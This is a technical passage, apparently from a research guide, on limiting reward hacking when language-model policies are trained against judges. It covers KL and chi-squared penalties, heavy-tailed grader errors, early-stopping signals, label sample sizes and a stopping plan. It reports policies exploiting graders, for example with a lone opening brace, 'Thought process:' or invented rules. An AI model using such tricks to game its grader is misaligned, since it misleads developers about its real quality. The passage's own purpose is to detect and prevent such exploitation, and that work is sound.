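For σ = 1 and a target of 8 nats, this gives λ = 0.25. It is only a starting value, because reinforcement learning uses more KL than the ideal solution for the same increase in reward.

Many developers avoid the conversion by choosing a target KL and letting the training program adjust λ, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The program raises λ when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when the KL is below.

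The most defensible way to choose the KL target is to do a trial run without a penalty. The team saves checkpoints, records the KL of each, and has a trusted reference score a sample of answers from each. The target is then the KL of the checkpoint with the highest reference score, or slightly less, because overshooting usually does more harm than undershooting.

A target found this way holds only for a similar grader. In runs by Wang, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy began to exploit a 3-billion-parameter judge at 5.0 to 7.3 nats per answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy began to exploit a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family at 13.5 to 15.8 nats, in the two runs that recorded it. A 10-nat limit would have stopped training before exploitation reached Wang's threshold in the second pairing but not in the first. Neither pairing clearly improved the policy's accuracy, so these figures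 don't show how much KL a useful run needs.

GRPO makes the KL coefficient harder to interpret. The version that Liu and colleagues used divides each answer's difference from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. With two answers per group, scores of 8.9 and 9.0 produce the same training signal as scores of 2 and 9. As a policy approaches the judge's maximum score, the differences in reward shrink, but this division scales them back up while the penalty coefficient stays the same. A penalty that balances the reward early in training may therefore be too weak later. GRPO also averages the penalty over an answer's tokens, so the same coefficient allows a long answer more total KL than a short one.

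### What the penalty did in tests

Gao and colleagues trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths. A penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same whatever the penalty strength, including no penalty. They therefore compare the effect of the penalty to early stopping.

At the same KL, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward (the score from the reward model they trained against) than unpenalized ones but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. A likely reason is that the penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising the score, so more of the KL comes from changes that do raise it. A penalized run therefore looks better than it is to a developer who sees only the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be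 particularly sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and their largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters. They compared coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Gold reward declined similarly at every setting, and they concluded that the penalty could not prevent reward hacking.

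This is good evidence against those four coefficients but not against every penalty, since a strong enough one must prevent the decline, if only by keeping the policy where it started. Liu and colleagues plotted the rewards from both judges but not the KL of each run, so it is unclear how close each coefficient kept the policy to its starting point. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards may also have weakened the penalty as scores approached the maximum.

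Strong KL penalties helped in the DPO experiments by Ye and colleagues but also kept the policy close to the mistakes it had already learned.

### Whether current recipes use a penalty

Recent research on reinforcement learning against judges and verifiers often leaves out the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set it to zero by default because it brought no improvement, both when they trained policies and when they trained the judges with GRPO. Wang used none, and neither did *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which also trained policies with GRPO against language-model judges. *Wrong the Same Way* describes training with little or no KL penalty as common.

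The practice is not universal. *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (2025), a small applied project, kept a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to keep the policy close to its fine-tuned starting point. The project deliberately used no evaluation data during reinforcement learning, so it offers little evidence that 0.1 was a good choice. These are all research recipes, and companies may train their commercial models differently.

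Without a KL penalty, the step limit, the learning rate and the limit on each update still restrict how far a policy can move. But these settings don't fix the total distance in advance, so the team has to measure KL to know how far the policy has moved.

### What a limit of K nats can exclude

Suppose the initial policy shows some behavior, such as padding its answers or praising its own work, with probability q. If training makes the policy behave this way in a share s of its answers, the KL divergence must be at least

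s · log(s/q) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − q))

For a complete switch, s = 1, this is log(1/q). The table gives the minimum cost in nats.

| Initial probability of the behavior | Cost of 10% of answers | Cost of 50% | Cost of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

A limit of 5 nats therefore doesn't prevent the policy from switching completely to an exploit it already uses 2% of the time. If the policy uses the exploit 0.1% of the time, the limit prevents a complete switch but still allows the exploit in about 80% of answers. A limit of 15 nats would allow a complete switch to something the policy originally did once in three million answers.

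Useful behavior requires just as much KL divergence as an exploit that starts out equally rare. A policy that solves a kind of problem 2% of the time needs at least 3.9 nats to solve it every time. A KL limit therefore favors whatever the initial policy already does often, and it protects against exploitation only when the exploits are much rarer than the improvements the developer wants.

Most limits also apply to the average KL over prompts. If a policy switches completely to a behavior that initially had a 0.1% probability on one prompt in ten, and doesn't change on the rest, its average KL is only 0.69 nats. A developer worried about a particular group of prompts needs to measure KL on that group separately.

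Sampling also gives the grader some protection against rare exploits, since training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers engineered the judge to accept a certain kind of wrong answer but did not seed the policy with such answers. Only 5 of the policy's 76,800 sampled answers were of that kind, and exploitation never began. At that frequency, switching entirely to such answers would have required a KL of at least 9.6 nats. The run had no KL penalty, so rarity alone was enough to protect the judge for 300 steps, though exploitation might have begun in a longer run.

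### Rare answers with enormous errors

The argument so far concerns how many answers an exploit can take over. If the grader's errors can be extremely large, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward by exploiting those errors in only a tiny share of its answers, while barely increasing the KL.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, for example like 1/x². They call other distributions, such as the normal distribution, light-tailed.

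Kwa et al. (2024) proved that if the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward within any KL limit above zero, however small. If true quality is light-tailed, that policy's true quality can be barely higher than the initial policy's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof works by moving a little probability to very rare answers. Suppose the grader's error exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹² under the initial policy. A policy that puts 0.1% of its answers in that region gains at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 points of proxy reward, with no true gain. Its KL from the initial policy is

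0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, 0.02 nats would buy at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 points.

With a tail of 1/x², the policy can gain the same 1,000 points with even less KL divergence by favoring answers with larger errors. Errors above a billion have probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the policy needs to put only one answer in a million there. That takes about 0.00003 nats, roughly 700 times less, because the KL divergence per answer grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the gain per answer grows in proportion to the error.

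With heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective also has no optimal policy, because the average of exp(r(y)/λ) is infinite for every λ.

With light tails, limiting KL does limit the average proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, so no penalty is needed to prevent a decline.

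To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score tens of thousands of random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's rewards for random sequences. Starling's rewards for random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

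They also searched directly for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring for these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

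Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails, and they explain the fall in gold reward much as Gao and colleagues did, by errors that depend on true quality. They describe a grader whose scores are right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the grader happened to overrate, so true quality stops rising however hard a policy optimizes.

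### Bounded scores

A grader that gives every answer a score within a fixed range cannot have heavy-tailed errors. If the range has width B, a policy within K nats of the initial one can raise its average score by at most

B · √(K/2)

For a judge that scores from 0 to 9, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average score by at most 0.9 points. Giving an extreme answer 0.1% of the time, as in the heavy-tailed example, would add less than 0.01 points.

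The range must apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer instead caps the average reward, a policy with heavy-tailed rewards can reach the cap through rare extreme answers with almost no KL divergence. The KL penalty then favors leaving the rest of the policy unchanged.

Clipping can also cause problems when the true reward itself has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its rewards are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the agent isn't trained to avoid the ruinous one more strongly.

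Bounded scores do not prevent ordinary exploitation. At 2 nats, the formula already allows the whole range of scores, and policies learned to exploit both Liu and colleagues' judges and Wang's, whose rewards lay between 0 and 1. The errors they exploited were therefore common or easy to reach, and a KL limit is poorly suited to excluding such errors.

### Limiting a different divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that KL is the wrong distance to limit. They suggest the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead:

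χ²(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy makes an answer a thousand times more likely, that answer counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 999 in the χ² average. χ² therefore penalizes moving towards rare answers much more than KL does.

| Change in the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| All answers switch to a behavior with initial probability 2% | 3.9 | 49 |
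| All answers switch to a behavior with initial probability 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0.1% of answers move to a region with initial probability 10⁻¹² | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the heavy-tailed example. A KL limit hardly restricts this change, while a χ² limit of 1 would allow the policy to put only about one answer in a million in that region.

Laidlaw and colleagues also derived a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the initial policy's answers, and measure each kind of reward in its own standard deviations on those answers. Then

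true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the policy has moved to χ² = 1. The square-root term is then 0.6. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations. If the proxy reward has risen by only 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

This result is useful because a developer needs gold labels only for answers from the initial policy, to estimate ρ. It also suggests how strong the penalty should be. The developer maximizes the proxy reward minus λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the initial answers. For σ = 1, λ is 0.6 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.31 when ρ = 0.95. Laidlaw and colleagues know of no comparable rule for the KL coefficient and had to search a wider range of values for it.

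The guarantee is harder to meet when the policy needs to change a lot. If a behavior goes from 2% of outputs to all of them, χ² is 49, and a proxy with ρ = 0.8 must rise by more than 4.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. A penalty based on the formula will therefore often block real learning as well.

In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best coefficient.

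| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because an unpenalized run that stopped at its peak might have done as well. The advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between the KL runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence that χ² is better. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that χ² worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more to a developer who can't use gold rewards to find the best coefficient.

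The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes. It could stay close to the original policy in each decision, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still end up with dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing the KL between the two policies' decisions gave a true reward no better than the original policy's. Penalizing the divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies produced over time improved the true reward a lot, with either KL or χ². They expect the same problem for language models that act as agents over many turns, so a KL limit on single responses is a poor guide to how far such an agent has moved from the original model.

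### When a KL limit is a sound control

Before relying on a limit, a developer should estimate how often the initial policy already makes mistakes that the grader accepts. When Wang paired the smaller policy with the 3-billion judge, about 76% of the early training answers were wrong and the judge accepted 27% of those, so about 20% of all answers were accepted mistakes. Switching entirely to such answers requires a KL of at least log(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats, much less than the policy's KL when exploitation began. No limit that leaves room for learning would have prevented the policy from exploiting this judge.

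A KL limit protects better when the initial policy rarely makes mistakes that the grader accepts. If a careful check of 3,000 initial answers finds no such mistakes, we can be about 95% confident that they make up less than 0.1% of answers. A limit of 0.37 nats would then keep them to at most about 10% of answers, and a limit of 1 nat to about 22%. Best-of-n can improve the policy within such limits, since choosing the best of four answers uses at most 0.64 nats. Reinforcement learning usually can't, because it uses more KL for the same improvement. The check also finds only mistakes that the person or model checking can recognize.

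The grader's scores should have a fixed range, or at least no extreme outliers. If the reward is an open-ended quantity, such as profit or the speed of a program, a small KL is weak evidence of how much of the reward is genuine.

The team should repeat the trial run when the grader changes, unless the only change is more preference data for the same kind of reward model. The extra data should raise the useful budget only slightly.

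A team that can get gold labels at several checkpoints gains little from a KL penalty, because keeping the best checkpoint has the same effect and requires no coefficient. A KL limit is more useful when nobody can check the run during training, provided the team has already measured the KL at which a similar run's gold score peaked.

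## Deciding when to stop without true labels

A KL limit is based on earlier runs. A team that can check the current run can do better if it watches the right signal, though some signals take far more resources to measure than others.

The grader's own score takes no extra work to obtain, but it doesn't show when to stop. In every main run by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or near the last checkpoint. Held-out labels from a weak grader take little extra work and are only slightly better. In the NLP experiments by Burns and colleagues, using them to choose when to stop recovered about a third of the PGR lost by training past the peak.

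### A signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues found a more useful signal that needs no judge. They compare the policy's answers under two prompts, one with only the question, as in training, and one that also contains the rubric. The policy does far better with the rubric in its prompt. Even before training, its rubric-prompted answers to medical questions scored 0.75 with the reference panel, and no checkpoint without the rubric came within 0.45 of the rubric-prompted score.

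They call the difference between the two versions the self-internalization gap:

Δ = average of [log π(o | question) − log π(o | question, rubric)] / T

Here o is an answer the policy wrote with the rubric in its prompt, and T is its length in tokens. The average covers ten answers to each of 300 questions. For example, a 200-token answer with a log-probability of −180 with the rubric in the prompt and −240 without it contributes (−240 + 180)/200 = −0.3. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. If training instead teaches the policy tricks that only fool the grader, it no longer brings the policy closer to its own rubric-guided answers, which is probably why the gap stops closing.

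In the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 over training and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but kept closing until the end with GPT-OSS-120B.

The position of the peak is better evidence than the correlation, because any two curves that rise steeply and then flatten will correlate strongly. But a margin of 100 steps is about a fifth of a run, and the results for the three policy sizes trained against GPT-4o-mini are more precise.

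| Policy | Peak of the panel's score | Peak of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32 billion | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint's, while stopping at the grader's highest score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below it. Both differences are small because the panel's score fell only slowly after its peak. These runs show that the gap can be used to locate the panel's peak, but not how much reward this would preserve in a run where the panel's score collapses.

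Mahmoud and colleagues also checked two ways the signal could be misleading. The gap could close because the rubric-guided answers were getting worse, but the panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the medical run. It could also close just because answers were getting longer, but answers grew most in the runs with GPT-4o-mini, where the gap stopped closing.

The evidence comes from four main runs and two with larger policies, each done once with rubric rewards and a policy from the Qwen2.5 family. The method needs a text that spells out what a good answer contains, which a reward model or a program that checks final answers doesn't provide. The gap also can't reveal faults in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was still closing at the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

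### How many trusted labels a check needs

Trusted labels, from people or from a much better judge, measure real performance directly. The difficulty is that the declines are often small. Suppose accuracy falls from p₁ = 70% to p₂ = 67%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each checkpoint answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed per checkpoint is

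n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 questions. Detecting a fall of six points takes about a quarter as many, and detecting a fall of 1.5 points takes about four times as many.

Giving every checkpoint the same questions reduces the number a lot. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and with separate sets one checkpoint may get more of the hard ones by chance. With shared questions this source of error cancels, and only the questions on which the verdict changes matter. If c is the share of questions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and δ is the fall in accuracy, then

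n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (c − δ²) / δ²

| Share of questions whose verdict changes | Questions needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 43% (as if the two checkpoints' answers were unrelated) | 3,760 |
| 30% | 2,600 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 9% (6% become wrong, 3% become right) | 780 |
| 5% | 430 |

Neighboring checkpoints give similar answers, so c is often small, but random sampling of answers raises it. A policy that gets a question right half the time will often answer it correctly at one checkpoint and incorrectly at the next, even if training has not changed the policy. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise.

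A team can also use fewer labels by checking only the answers that the grader accepted. If the grader accepts every correct answer, accuracy is again p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The team can calculate p from the grader's decisions, so it needs trusted labels only to estimate q. Suppose the grader accepts 75% of answers at one checkpoint and 80% at the next, while accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. Then q rises from about 7% to 16%, and roughly 1,060 labels per checkpoint would detect the fall, even if the checkpoints answer different questions. If the grader also rejects some correct answers, this method underestimates accuracy, but it can still show the trend if the rate of those rejections is stable.

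The same labels can also correct the training signal. In their digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates. The share of correct answers rose and the share of copied hints fell, even when they audited only a random quarter of accepted answers, but they tested this only on a very small model.

Some developers of large models already do something similar. Xiaomi regularly audited its agents' records for exploits throughout reinforcement learning, according to its technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A grader set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero before the update. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% for both models in the report, not counting any the audits missed.

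### Acting on a noisy score

Even with trusted labels, scores go up and down by chance, so a team needs a rule for deciding when a decline is real. A common rule is to stop after k declines in a row and keep the best checkpoint. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, studied this rule for cloud platforms that train models for many customers. Their method compares each evaluation score with the previous one and resets the count after any rise. By default, it ends a reinforcement learning job after two declines in a row.

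They tested it only in a simulator, with artificial score curves. In 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest, it rose throughout, apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Share of stopped jobs that were really declining | Share of declining jobs stopped | Share of healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
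| Always stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed stopping point caught every declining job but also ended most of the healthy ones, which is a reason for caution about copying a step limit from an earlier run.

The best value of k depends on how often the team evaluates. In the simulation, each job received a new score after every 15% of its training, so few scores remained after the peak. The rule stopped 127 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, and only two with k = 4. The platform saved 24% of its planned computing time when it evaluated every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it evaluated every 30%.

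The rule got gradually worse as noise increased. At a noise standard deviation of 0.12, 81% of the jobs it stopped were really declining, and it caught 70% of the declining jobs. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the method on records of real training runs.

Real runs could be harder because many level off. When the score is flat and the errors are independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in decreasing order. The chance that this happens at least once is 77% over ten evaluations and 97% over twenty. Stopping on a flat curve does no harm if the team keeps the best checkpoint, but a slow improvement smaller than the noise looks the same. Stopping only when the score falls a minimum amount below its best is therefore safer than counting declines of any size.

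### When the validation set resembles the training data

A trusted set only tests the model on the kinds of questions it contains. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak preference labels from one dataset and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. The graders had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

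One setting also used early stopping based on validation data from HelpSteer3, the training dataset. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the student was than its grader on each dataset.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 (training dataset) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Early stopping on HelpSteer3 | +2.5 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
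| Confidence loss | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| Penalty on changes to internal representations | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

Early stopping on familiar data helped on all three datasets, so a validation set of familiar data is better than none. But a developer who judged the methods by HelpSteer3 alone would have rejected the confidence loss, which did better than early stopping on the other two datasets. Good results on HelpSteer3 did not always carry over, either. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with the representation penalty beat its grader there by 0.3 points but fell 2.6 points behind it on Anthropic Helpful.

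A trusted set that looks like the training data can miss most of what goes wrong on other datasets, however accurate its labels are. With ordinary training, students were on average 1 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.4 points below it on the others. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. The rest came from the difference between the datasets and would remain with true labels. The study measured the accuracy of reward models and did not optimize policies against them at scale, so it doesn't show how far a policy's turning point would differ between datasets.

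### Stopping with a guarantee

Some stopping rules need no true labels during training, but they require a bound on how wrong the grader can be. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives one of these rules from the geometry of small decision problems, such as moving an agent around a grid.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies define a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward grows as its point moves in that direction. The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions with an angle θ between them. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

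Inside the solid, optimization can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, so its path turns away from the proxy's direction by some angle φ. The proxy reward still rises, but if φ + θ exceeds 90°, the true reward may fall.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early stopping method that provably avoids the fall. The condition follows from the two angles. Training is safe for every true reward within θ of the proxy as long as

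cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the rate at which the proxy reward rises per unit of distance, divided by what that rate would be if no face were in the way. If θ is at most 10°, training can continue until this ratio drops to 17%. If θ may be as large as 30°, training has to stop at 50%, and at 60° it has to stop at 87%, which may be almost immediately. With steepest ascent the ratio never rises again after it falls, so training should stop the first time it crosses the threshold.

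The rule gives up reward because it protects against the worst true reward that the bound allows. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented a fall in true reward in every case but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. Optimizing randomly generated proxies lowered the true reward at some point in only 19.3% of their experiments, so a cautious rule will often stop runs that would have kept improving.

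The guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues in the previous section has the same form and is closer to something a language model developer could use. It applies to the policy's total movement, while the rule by Karwowski and colleagues applies to each step. The correlation ρ between proxy and true reward is the cosine of an angle, so ρ = 0.8 corresponds to about 37°. The guarantee requires the proxy gain divided by √χ² to exceed the sine of that angle, √(1 − ρ²) = 0.6. In practice, χ² is hard to estimate because a few answers that have become thousands of times more likely can dominate it and may not appear in the sample.

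### Choosing n for best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no training, so a developer can test many values of n with a single set of labels. *HedgeTune*, a method from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), finds the best setting for this kind of selection, such as the value of n. In the paper's experiments, HedgeTune did significantly better than standard best-of-n.

If t(u) is the average gold reward of answers with rank u, the gold reward from best-of-n is the average of t(u) under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. A developer who has gold labels for one sample of answers can therefore estimate t and calculate the gold reward for every n.

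Suppose t(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰. Quality then rises with the grader's score up to about the 86th percentile and falls steeply after that, reaching 0.2 for the highest-scoring answers. The formula gives a gold reward of n/(n + 1) − 0.8n/(n + 20).

| n | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.38 |

The best choice is n = 5. Most of the information about the peak comes from answers near the top of the ranking. The collapse happens in the top 1%, and a random sample of 500 answers contains only about five of those, so the developer should label extra high-scoring answers and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

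Another option is soft best-of-n, which depends less on the single highest score. It chooses among the candidates at random but favors those with higher scores. A parameter β sets how strongly it favors them, from no preference at zero to ordinary best-of-n at infinity. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this with 75 candidates on models that control robots and reports a modest improvement. When β was too high, the selection followed overestimated scores, and when it was too low, it wasted useful information. No single value was best for both safety and task success under every type of grader error. Soft best-of-n therefore doesn't remove the need to measure the peak.

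### Forecasting exploitation before training

An audit of the grader before training can be cheaper than monitoring, and it may show which exploit the policy will find. In the experiments from *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the researchers studied 14 known patterns that fool language-model judges, such as answering with a single opening brace or with the words "Thought process:". For each one they calculated the exposure, the number of rewarded answers that the starting policy would produce per training step:

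exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and gave 256 answers per step. If 2% of its answers show a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 accepted answers with the pattern per step.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, one more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six.

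Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The main-run patterns had collected 234 to 804 rewarded answers before exploitation took hold. At a constant 3.1 rewarded answers per step, that would take about 75 to 260 steps. In practice it is faster, because training makes the pattern more common. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though still within the recorded windows. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of the main runs.

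Several results limit how useful such a forecast is for setting a budget. Exposure didn't predict which pattern would take over later. In three of the four runs where the more common pattern took over first, the other one had replaced it by step 300. When the researchers made the judge reject the winning pattern by rule, another pattern took its place, and exploitation started only 10 to 20 steps later. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group. On easy problems, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold.

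Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of the patterns, so the researchers added them to the fine-tuning data. A clean audit therefore means only that known tricks are rare.

Other forecasts have had mixed success. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used the frozen starting policy to calculate how much an update should change exploitation. In some cases, this did not predict what happened in a coding or arithmetic run. Wang's formulas for how far a policy would exploit new judges were off by about 0.1 at best. An audit can tell a developer which flaw to fix and how soon to start looking for exploitation, but it can't replace checks during the run.

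### A stopping plan

This plan is for a team that trains a policy against a rubric judge or reward model and can get several thousand trusted labels. Its numbers are based on the assumptions that a 3-point fall matters and that about 9% of verdicts change between the checkpoints being compared.

1. **Collect two trusted sets before training.** Each has about 800 questions, and a good part of them come from sources other than the training prompts. The team uses one set during the run and opens the other only once, at the end. The judge or people who label the answers should make different mistakes from the grader.
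2. **Audit the starting policy.** Sample about 4,000 answers to the training prompts, check those that the grader accepts, and sort the mistakes by pattern. If any pattern would earn more than one or two rewards per step, fix the grader and repeat the audit, since another flaw may take its place.
3. **Save a checkpoint and log the cheap signals every 2% of the planned run.** These are the grader's score, the KL per answer from the initial policy, the mean answer length and, if there is a rubric, the self-internalization gap. None of them is a reason to stop by itself. A sudden acceleration in the score, a jump in length or a reversal of the gap is a reason to do the next check early.
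4. **Score the first trusted set every 10% of the run, always with the same questions.** Without a KL penalty, evenly spaced steps are also roughly evenly spaced in √KL, the scale on which Gao and colleagues found regular curves.
5. **Read answers at every check.** A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a trick that the policy uses 5% of the time. The team should also read some of the answers that the grader scored highest.
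6. **Pause when the trusted score is clearly below its best value at two checks in a row.** "Clearly" means by more than two standard errors of the paired difference, which is about 2.1 points here. The team should also pause if the readers find a new trick that is becoming more common. A pause costs little if the team can resume from the last checkpoint.
7. **Locate the start of the decline.** Wang and colleagues found that comparing only the first and last checkpoints shows when an exploit has become obvious, which can be long after it emerged. The successful searches in their case studies began with a broad sweep and then narrowed the interval in which the behavior rose sharply. With 50 saved checkpoints, repeated halving takes about six comparisons.
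8. **Keep the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best.** The curve is usually flat near its peak, so this gives up little and leaves less time for exploitation. Then compare it with the initial policy on the second trusted set. If it isn't better, keep the initial policy and improve the grader.

Ten checks of 800 questions each require 8,000 labels, more than most teams can collect from experts. A stronger judge can label all of them if people verify a random sample of its verdicts, especially on answers that both it and the grader accept.

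The plan fails if the trusted judge misses the same errors as the grader. Steps 4 and 6 would not have stopped the run by Liu and colleagues in which the policy cited invented rules. Only reading the answers would have done so, and readers may miss subtler tricks. Wang and colleagues' case studies mainly involved shortcuts that leave visible traces in the wording or structure of answers, and they warn that their strategy may not work for less visible ones.

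The average can also hide a decline on one kind of question. In a sample of 800 questions, a group of 200 is large enough to detect a fall of about six points but not three. A team that worries about a particular group, such as medical questions, needs a larger sample of that group.

Repeated use makes the trusted set less reliable. A team that tries twenty graders, learning rates and penalties and keeps whichever run scores best on the same 800 questions has started to optimize against those questions. The team can use the second set to detect this once, and after that it has to collect a new one.
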